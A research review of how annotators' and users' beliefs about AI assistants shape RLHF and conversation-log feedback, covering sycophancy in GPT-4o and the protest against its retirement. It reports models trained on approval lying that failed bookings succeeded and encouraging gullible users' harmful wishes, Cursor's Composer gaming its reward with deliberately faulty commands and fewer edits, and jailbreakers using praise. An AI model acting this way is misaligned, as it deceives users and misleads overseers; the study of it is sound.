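*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) models how annotators' beliefs about an agent's ability affect their feedback. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An annotator who expects the car to drive perfectly should prefer the short road, but if training produces a car that sometimes swerves, that preference could send it over the edge. The model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces a path's reward with a measure of how good its moves would be if the agent then behaved as the annotator expects.

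In simulations on a grid with cliffs, agents usually did best when the simulated annotator had accurate beliefs about how they moved. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.92 on average when the annotator knew this, but 1.71 when the annotator believed it moved at random 30% of the time. An exception was an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better when the annotator believed it never did so (3.11) than when the annotator knew the truth (1.47).

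They also tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices. Some participants first watched a simulated car drive safely, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no such video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from the third.

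This experiment shows more directly than the dataset studies that beliefs about an AI can change pairwise choices, because the researchers assigned the videos at random. But it tested confidence in the car's ability rather than tool or interlocutor framing, and a person can be very confident in a tool. The crash may also have made participants more cautious about driving in general. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the choices they felt extremely confident about.

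Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators typical examples of what the current model does before they choose. They warn that a developer could misuse this method by selecting flattering examples. The advice would help with beliefs that can be true or false, such as whether an assistant can search the web. It is less clear what the correct framing would be, or whether a developer should try to instil one.

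*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) is about beliefs about what the AI has just done. In an early experiment by other researchers, evaluators praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could still use the praise as evidence that they wanted the ball grasped.

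Lang and Forré treat an evaluator's score as a sum over features, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values it. The evaluator scores the features they believe are present, but the developer wants the score for the features that are actually present. The feedback does not always determine that score. For example, if an annotator believes that every confident summary is accurate and every hesitant one is inaccurate, the developer cannot tell from her scores whether she values accuracy or confidence. The developer could tell if she also scored a hesitant summary that she believed was accurate. The theory requires a good model of the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building one with the help of large AI models, but they have not tested this.

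An assistant could also correct a user's mistaken belief about what it has understood during the conversation. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), 30 people taught a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards. One version of the agent estimated what the teacher thought it knew. When the teacher's belief seemed wrong, the agent said what the teacher appeared to be teaching and which other rule it had not yet ruled out. People then chose more informative cards than they did with agents that could not track their beliefs. Similar feedback might help a user who overestimates what an assistant has understood, whatever their framing.

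### Data that comes close

No public dataset appears to record both how annotators framed an assistant and which responses they chose. *Sentiment Matters* (2025) describes a dataset with some of the necessary parts, including 2,136 exchanges between people and the conversational agents of shared self-driving vehicles, and surveys on how human each agent seemed and how people felt about its responses. The dataset does not include choices between alternative responses.

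The closest match is an experiment by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. It assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks, rated each conversation, and once a week placed the AI on a scale from tool to friend. They rated one model at a time, so the ratings cannot show how framing affects a choice between two responses.

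People rated the warmer versions 7.4 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones, but no more helpful. The engagement gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, so a reward model trained on first impressions would overestimate how much people like a warm assistant after a month. People with the warmer versions also came to see the AI as relatively more of a friend than a tool, so an assistant's behaviour can change the framing.

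## Learning from corrections in conversation logs

Developers can also train on what users write after a response, without asking anyone to rate or compare responses. When the tenant replies that her lease summary left out a fee, the conversation log already contains her request, the faulty summary and the correction. The studies below show what a developer can learn from each kind of reply, but not which users write each kind, because none of them recorded whether users saw the assistant as a tool or an interlocutor.

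### From a reply to a training example

A program first has to identify which messages comment on the previous response. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) used a language model to do this in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* and extracted over 170,000 pieces of feedback. They sort feedback into one positive category and four negative ones, which the table applies to the lease summary.

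| Kind of feedback | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, that's what I needed." |
| Rephrasing | "Summarise the lease again, with every fee." |
| Pointing out an error without a fix | "This summary is wrong." |
| Pointing out an error with a fix | "You left out the fee for leaving early. Add it." |
| Asking for clarification | "What would it cost me to leave early?" |

The simplest way to learn from a user's reply is to classify it as approval or disapproval, then train the model so that responses that drew praise become more likely and those that drew complaints become less likely. A developer can use more of the reply's content by having a model rewrite the earlier response to address the complaint, then training on the rewrite.

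### How much feedback the logs contain

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They took 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from the Chatbot Arena, where people go to compare models. The other 34 came from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations.

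Feedback appeared in 58% of second messages in the LMSYS conversations and 88% of those in WildChat. From the fifth message on, it appeared in 109 of 111 messages. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

These figures probably overstate how often users give feedback. The LMSYS conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback, and people who got a good answer at once may never write a fifth message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify messages from WildChat as a whole. Of the messages after the opening request, 55% moved on to something new, 36% tried again with some feedback, 7% repeated the request without adding anything and 2% expressed praise. Liu and colleagues found feedback in 92% of the follow-up messages in their WildChat sample. The share evidently depends on which conversations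 researchers pick and what they count as feedback, since a question about a missing detail could be feedback or a new request.

Automatic detection was poor. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, chose the right label out of six for 49% of messages. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Feedback was so common that flagging messages at random would have produced no more false alarms. Two of the researchers agreed reasonably well when they labelled the same conversations (0.60 on the six labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the task isn't hopeless.

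### When praise rewards the wrong response

Liu and colleagues found that praise could be misleading feedback. In both collections, they compared 1,000 requests whose answers drew praise with 1,000 chosen at random. An automatic scorer rated the requests that led to praise as slightly more toxic. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise a model for answering an inappropriate request instead of refusing.

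In LMSYS, requests that led to praise were also of lower quality than other requests. Many came from people trying to "jailbreak" a model, or get around its safeguards, and they used praise to encourage it to go further. Like the owners of the virtual dogs, these users were teaching, but they were teaching behavior the developer didn't want. A developer who rewarded every praised response would train the model to comply with jailbreaks, much as ratings can train a model to flatter.

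In WildChat, by contrast, requests followed by praise had the highest average quality, perhaps because users were pleased with a good answer to a demanding question. Praise such as "great job" can therefore mean different things in logs from different products.

Models refused fewer than 3% of requests, and refusals were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

### Training on complaints

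Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model improve. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to users' requests, sometimes taking the complaint into account and sometimes not. They trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers, using 20,000 conversations for each version. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions with one follow-up each, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. The table gives the scores after training on WildChat.

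| Training | Short questions, Vicuna | Short questions, Mistral | Complex requests, Vicuna | Complex requests, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Approval and disapproval only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints, ignoring the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
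| New answers that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Taking complaints into account gave both models their best scores on short questions. On complex requests, it did worse than imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Training on LMSYS gave the same result for complex requests, but only Vicuna benefited on short ones.

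Liu and colleagues suggest that this training may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes. Suppose the tenant asks for a summary and then asks for it in two sentences. The training example pairs her first request with a two-sentence answer, although that request didn't specify a length. A model that learns to guess in this way may do well on a vague question but depart from a request that fully states what the user wants.

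Jin and colleagues got better results from rewrites. Their model's answers beat the original ChatGPT answers in 52% of comparisons on WildChat requests, against 46% for a model trained on rewrites made without the user's reply. One difference is that their method also used the original answer as an example of what to avoid, while Liu and colleagues' models were only trained to imitate the new answers. Jin and colleagues found that imitation alone worked less well.

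They also filtered the rewrites heavily, removing any that an existing reward model scored below the original answer. Without this filter, the gain on their main test fell from about 23 percentage points to 2.5. The filter took into account a summary of each user's past preferences, but it could still remove a rewrite that did what the user had asked for.

### Whether the tests missed the benefit

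In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who had devised the classification, defended this kind of data in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that feedback does help models fix their mistakes, but that the language models used as judges often fail to detect the improvement.

The experiment started with strong answers to 500 hard questions. A model planted an error in each, in four different ways. One error removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so it would delete every account. A large model and a small one then tried to improve the faulty answers, with different amounts of help.

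| What the model learned from the feedback | Errors fixed by the large model | Errors fixed by the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no feedback) | 86% | 49% |
| That something was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What was wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Of the studies here, this one comes closest to measuring how much it helps to put a correction into words. Bare disapproval produced about a third as much improvement as full instructions. However, the model that planted the errors also wrote the feedback, so the feedback was always right, unlike real users' feedback. Even the most detailed feedback explained how to fix the answer but not why it mattered to the user, so the experiment did not test the kind of description that Sumers and colleagues studied.

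Another model then judged the revised answers without seeing the feedback. For the large model, the judge preferred the revision made without feedback more often (38% to 27%, with the rest tied). Even when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 55% of the time. Judges were worse at spotting errors that a capable model could not fix unaided, and they seemed to favour changes of style over substance.

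The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. This evidence is weaker because the model that judged whether a problem was fixed agreed only slightly with human annotators (0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). That model also saw the user's feedback, so it may have counted a problem as fixed because the revision did what the user said.

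GPT-4 scored both of Liu and colleagues' tests, so biased judging could explain part of the poor result they found on complex requests. But GPT-4's scores also showed gains on the short questions, so a general bias against feedback cannot be the whole explanation. The 2026 experiments also involved revising individual answers, without training any model on the feedback, although the researchers expect their findings to carry over to training.

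### Judging each word in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use a reply without writing a new answer. Their method asks how likely the model would have been to write each word of its original answer if it had seen the user's reply first:

signal for a word = log [P(word, given the conversation and the reply) / P(word, given the conversation)]

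Both probabilities also depend on the earlier words in the answer. A positive signal makes the word more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes-or-no answer. The assistant writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of continuing after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.1. The signal is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, so training discourages the extra words. If the complaint raises the probability of "YES" itself from 0.8 to 0.9, the signal is about +0.1, and training slightly reinforces it. When a user changes the subject, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing.

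The researchers trained models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that others had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, improved on all five of their main tests, usually by one to three points. A smaller model gained eight points on one test of general helpfulness but lost about one on mathematics and coding. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still improved at following instructions but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

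The method requires a user reply, so the researchers dropped about 6,000 conversations that ended after one answer. It also cannot distinguish well-meant replies from manipulative ones. If a jailbreaker praises a harmful answer and the praise makes that answer look more likely in hindsight, training will reinforce it.

### Separating corrections from preferences

A single reply can contain several requests that should affect the model differently. A tenant who asked for a lease summary might reply, "You left out the exit fee. Could you also compare the deposit to a library fine? And recommend a moving company." Any good lease summary for a tenant should include the exit fee, but few tenants want the comparison, and the last request has nothing to do with the summary.

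*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this distinction. A language model splits each reply into parts and compares each part with the original task. It labels a part "Fix" if every good answer must satisfy it, "Spec" if it is an optional refinement, and "Null" if it gives no reliable guidance for that task. In logs from real users, about 19% of the parts were Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null.

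One add-on to the model learns from the Fix parts and changes the model's default answers. A second learns from the Spec parts. It takes each new request and the default answer as input, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a refinement. The tenant's library comparison might therefore affect the answer to a later request for a playful explanation without appearing in every lease summary.

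Training on real feedback improved a 14-billion-parameter model's scores by about 3.8 points on a test of following instructions and 2.5 points on a test of general helpfulness. When the researchers used the Fix and Spec parts together to change the default answers, the scores were about two points lower on each test. When the second add-on was trained without examples of leaving an answer alone, the instruction-following score fell by 12 points. These results fit Liu and colleagues' explanation for their losses, because a model that applies one user's later wishes to everyone will often do things users didn't ask for.

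Don-Yehiya and colleagues faced the same problem when they selected real feedback for their test. Their model classified only 48% of it as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. As an example of feedback that isn't, they describe someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

### Products that learn from what users do

Cursor, the company behind the coding tool of that name, has described training on its customers' behaviour in two posts. The first, from September 2025, concerns Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how accepting or ignoring a suggestion becomes a reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion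 is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together these figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones.

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a retrained version as often as every five hours. In a test with users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

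The agent also learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. Cursor had discarded examples in which the agent issued a faulty command, so the agent began issuing faulty commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

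In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a Tencent Cloud method that needs no reply or rating from the user. They trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers finally left in place. When the system offers a suggestion, it records the text on either side of the cursor. Once the programmer has finished editing there, it saves whatever now stands between those two pieces of text. Another model trims this to the length of a suggestion, and the completion model is trained to give the trimmed version as its answer. The acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

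The method assumes that users feel responsible for the outcome and will therefore correct whatever is wrong. Shneiderman hoped tools would encourage this attitude. One subgroup of the managers studied by Wiles and colleagues may have checked less carefully because they saw the assistant as a colleague. If some users did the same with *Echo*, it would save the errors they left uncorrected as right answers. The Tencent researchers did not test this.

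### How framing could bias the logs

No study here tests how framing affects this data, so its effect can only be inferred. If users with interlocutor framing explain more, and users with tool framing more often regenerate or leave, the two groups will give developers different amounts of information about the same bad answer. Developers can learn what to change from an explanation, but not from a click on "regenerate". A user who leaves without comment could be disappointed or satisfied.

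The group that explains more would then be overcounted, like the partner users who gave feedback twice as often in the reward-model example. If that group also wants warmer answers, a model trained on explanations will become warmer than users as a whole would like, and collecting more conversations would not remove the bias.

Methods that extract content from replies would worsen the imbalance more than methods that count approval and disapproval. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes a system that turns replies into rules for better answers. Its instructions allow the list of rules to be empty if a user is satisfied but makes no specific suggestion, so a tool user's "fine" would produce no rules.

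Politeness could have the opposite effect. A user who treats the assistant as an interlocutor may decide not to complain, or may thank it before correcting it. Liu and colleagues found a few such mixed messages, including one in which the user called an answer good and then asked the model to continue from step 17. A program that detected only the compliment would record the exchange as a success.

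The quality of the data also depends on the product's design. In a code editor, a programmer who sees the assistant as a tool and rewrites its suggestion without comment leaves a complete correction, which *Echo* can use. Someone who copies a lease summary out of a chat window and fixes it in a word processor leaves no record of the correction in the chat log. Tool framing may therefore produce poor data in chat products and very good data in editors.

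Jin and colleagues expect people to give more written feedback once they know that a model learns from their replies. This might narrow the gap if tool users who now see no point in explaining errors started explaining them.

### Why simulated users are a poor substitute

A developer could avoid these biases by using language models as simulated users, but they give feedback very differently from people. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, collected 2,124 conversations between 146 people and an AI assistant about choosing gifts, travelling, cooking or learning a skill. They compared these with 1,856 conversations in which a language model played the user.

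| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only positive feedback | 99.6% | 25.1% |
| Gave only negative feedback | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Gave both | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Gave no feedback | 0.3% | 71.7% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 95.6% | 13.6% |
| Wrote politely | 99.8% | 4.7% |

The people were rarely rude, and about 95% of their conversations were neutral in tone. Wang and colleagues suggest that people "may see the assistant as a tool" and care more about clarity than courtesy. They did not ask participants how they saw the assistant, so this is a guess based on manners. Manners may not be a reliable sign of framing, since many of the people Manoli and colleagues interviewed said "please" to a chatbot they used for work.

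The two studies counted different things, so the high share of people who gave no feedback does not necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues' findings. Wang and colleagues looked for reactions to the assistant's answers, whereas Liu and colleagues also counted rephrased requests and questions about missing information. For example, a person planning a trip could ask three times for cheaper hotels without saying that the first list was bad.

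Simulated feedback is also easier to learn from. Li and colleagues checked whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific, well founded and possible to act on. It met all four conditions for 97% of tasks with simulated users and 50% of tasks with real ones. Comparing the same kinds of task barely narrowed the gap. Methods that work well with simulated users may therefore work less well with real ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, reported that their method adapted to a user's taste within 50 exchanges, but a language model played the user and also judged the results.

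Simulated users also rarely give up when real users do. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict when the user would leave in 735 real conversations that ended after eight exchanges. The best model named the right exchange 10.7% of the time, slightly less often than picking one of the eight at random would. The researchers then adjusted one model's internal activity to make it act more like a user and less like an assistant. With the strongest adjustment, it predicted an early exit in 67% of conversations instead of 48%, but it was no better at predicting when the person actually left.

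## The values that the feedback passes on

A model trained on feedback tends to acquire the traits that people rewarded, whether or not anyone meant to teach them. Feedback from users with tool framing should therefore favour obedience to instructions, short answers and factual accuracy, while feedback from users with interlocutor framing should favour warmth, agreement and consistency from one month to the next. No published study appears to have trained one model on each group's feedback and compared the results. The evidence comes from studies of single traits and only partly fits the prediction.

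Wanting brevity or obedience from an AI already looks like a doubtful sign of tool framing. People in general chose slightly less human-like responses in the preference datasets, so a taste for plain answers doesn't distinguish tool users from others. The professionals who wrote exhaustive instructions for an AI also wanted it to question unclear goals, and users trying to jailbreak a model praised it for complying.

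### How user ratings contributed to flattery in GPT-4o

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting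 flattery.

Adding a second signal can reverse what training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.8. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.56. If each has half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.60. The result flips once the ratings carry more than 40% of the weight.

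User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried it on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of responses and how they used the product. The users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for flattery, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. Similar signals had helped to train the model, so this check was likely to miss whatever the training had got wrong.

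The episode is good evidence that user ratings can favour flattery in a widely used product, but it doesn't show how much they contributed in this case. The update also changed memory and how recent the model's data was, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The ratings also didn't record how users saw ChatGPT, and a programmer who regards it as a tool may still press thumbs-up when it calls his code excellent.

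### Agreement without a friendly tone

People can like agreement even when it comes without warmth. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed users' actions when asked for personal advice. The models did so about 50% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

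The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit verdict against them. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. In both experiments, people rated the flattering AI's responses 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also felt more certain that they had been right and were less willing to apologise or make amends (by 28% for the imagined disputes and 10% for the real ones).

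In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 participants and put the models' excess endorsement at 49%. Participants again preferred the flattering models, even when the advice was bad, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

The experiment with imagined disputes also varied whether the responses sounded like a close friend or more like a machine. The friendly tone did not affect how strongly people believed they were in the right, and it slightly reduced flattery's advantage in getting them to return. A machine-like assistant that agrees with its user can therefore earn high ratings too.

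Tool framing might even make flattery more convincing. Participants described the flattering AI with words like "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. Someone who thinks of an AI as a neutral instrument may trust its agreement more than a friend's, because friends are expected to be partial. Cheng and colleagues did not compare people with different framings, so this is a conjecture.

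The experiment with real conflicts probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery. The researchers instructed the comparison model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so participants talked to an AI that either supported them or criticized them. The difference might have been much smaller if the comparison model had given frank but sympathetic advice.

### Training on simulated approval

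OpenAI changed several things at once in its update. To isolate the effect of training on approval, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, language models playing users approved or disapproved of Llama's responses, and the researchers trained Llama to make approved responses more likely. They continued until approval stopped rising.

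Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways to win approval. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and it agreed with extreme political opinions. When a ticket-booking tool failed, it often told users the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

The booking task is a problem for the idea that tool users reward accuracy. Someone booking a flight wants a correct report and may have no interest in companionship, but will still approve of a false confirmation if they can't see that the booking failed. Raters can reward accuracy only as far as they can check it. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and others in which RLHF led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions.

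In another experiment, most of the simulated users approved of sound advice. The rest were described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and approved when it supported their harmful wishes. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly. For example, if two users in 100 are gullible and each user approves only of the kind of answer they favour, a model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, but one that can tell the groups apart gets all 100 by giving each group the answer it favours.

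This result complicates the proposal to learn separate rewards for users with different preferences. A model with more information about the person rating it can adapt to that person's weaknesses as well as their tastes. Paid annotators are less exposed to this because the model usually has no information about them. Anthropic's early annotators were an exception, since they held the conversations themselves.

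Safeguards gave uneven protection. Adding data meant to teach safe behaviour did little to stop the model encouraging harmful wishes, even when that data made up three quarters of the training set. Using another model to screen out conversations with harmful answers stopped the lies in the booking task, but the trained model then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change.

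All the users were language models, so the experiments cannot show how many real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough. Gullibility is also different from interlocutor framing, because a user can see the assistant as a colleague and still distrust its advice.

### Warmth and factual errors

If feedback from interlocutor users made a model warmer, it might also make the model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five language models to imitate the rewrites, then asked the models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

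| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on questions alone was below nine points for each of the four subjects. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the rise in errors.

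Retraining can damage a model whatever the style, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on responses rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The change in errors ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. This gives some support to the idea that the plain style attributed to tool users goes with accuracy, although accuracy mostly stayed the same in two of the three models. The warm models' answers were also shorter than the originals (734 characters against 877 on average), so a preference for brevity need not discourage warmth.

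Some of the agreement may have come from how the researchers defined warmth, which included validating language. A model that learns to validate feelings could also validate false beliefs. The researchers trained the models on rewritten text rather than ratings, so the study tests how warmth affects accuracy but not whether feedback would produce warmth. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated warmer versions of a model as more engaging but no more helpful, which suggests that whether feedback produces warmth depends partly on whether a developer asks about engagement or helpfulness.

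Warmth and honesty may also be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. Many users with interlocutor framing might reward such disagreement, since a teacher or colleague who never contradicts anyone isn't very helpful.

### The protest against replacing GPT-4o

Users can also object when a developer replaces a model. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option.

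Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% expressed practical dependence on it, and 6% expressed both, which is nearly half of the posts about practical dependence. One user called the model a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice had been a huge blow to the business. This user does not fit neatly into either the tool framing or the interlocutor framing.

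Others objected mainly to having no say. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." A photographer might make a similar complaint about a discontinued camera, but this user wrote "who", as if referring to a person.

The percentages are of posts, not people, and each account posted about four times on average. About two thirds of the posts expressed neither attachment nor practical dependence. The hashtag called for the model's return, so people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to post under it. Lai also notes that people may exaggerate grief or outrage for a public audience.

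The rate of attachment also varied with language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found it in 78% of Japanese posts and 38% of English ones in the first 48 hours. The sample was only 150 posts, mostly from X and found through keyword searches, so the difference may not hold for users in general.

A much larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, August 2026), collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 40% of the posts with clear enough content gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its responses, and 29% users' rights. A post could count towards two reasons. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and 42% called for access to the model.

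GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family, sorted the posts into these categories. Wu had not finished checking the results, but on a sample of 200 posts, one person and five models agreed moderately well about the reasons.

The second attempt to save GPT-4o failed. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice, even though posting had reached its highest level of the whole period. Public pressure had earlier restored the model for about six months.

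This matters for oversight because replacing a model is the most complete correction a developer can make. Naito argues that once users are attached to a model, changes made for safety become harder to make for political or commercial reasons. Kirk and colleagues ended their trial with a small test of attachment. They told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye could not keep the AI running, so the choice doesn't show whether someone with the power to switch it off would refuse.

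### Whether newer models were less empathetic

Many protesters described the newer models as cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by sending identical scripted messages to three OpenAI models. The scripts covered 14 scenarios, including grief, panic attacks and a teenager looking for an AI friend. They ran each ten-turn scenario five times per model, and an automated judge scored every response out of 10.

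| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The models did not differ reliably on empathy, but they did on the other two measures. In a scenario about a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis during the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

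Keeman and Keeman's evidence does not establish their conclusion that users had mistaken a change in how the models handled risk for a loss of empathy. All three models scored near the top of the empathy scale, which left little room to detect a difference, and the researchers had instructed all three to be warm. They also tested GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5. An empathy score also would not capture a familiar way of talking or a history of working together, both of which Wu found among the protesters' reasons.

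The safety scores suggest a different problem with treating users' attachment to a model as feedback. A developer who kept GPT-4o because users loved it would have kept a model that was better at avoiding unsafe advice but worse at recognising crises. Users who had never been in a crisis could not have noticed that weakness.

### How a model could invite the framing that shaped it

Feedback could reinforce the framing it came from. If users who see the assistant as a friend reward warmth, training makes the next model warmer, which leads more users to see it as a friend and reward warmth in turn. Researchers have observed parts of this loop, but not all of it.

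| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users with interlocutor framing give different feedback | Indirect: people who believed a chatbot was caring rated it more highly than people who believed it was manipulative |
| Training on users' approval makes a model more agreeable | Observed with simulated users by Williams and colleagues, and probably in OpenAI's update |
| Training on users' approval makes a model warmer | Uncertain: choices in preference datasets slightly favour a less human-like tone |
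| A warmer model leads users to see it as more of a friend | Observed by Kirk and colleagues |
| The changed framing alters the feedback used to train the next model | Not observed |

The claim that a warmer model changes the framing has the strongest evidence, because Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to warmer or colder versions. The evidence is weakest for the step in which feedback returns to training. Testing that step would require training a second model on those participants' feedback and recruiting a second group of users.

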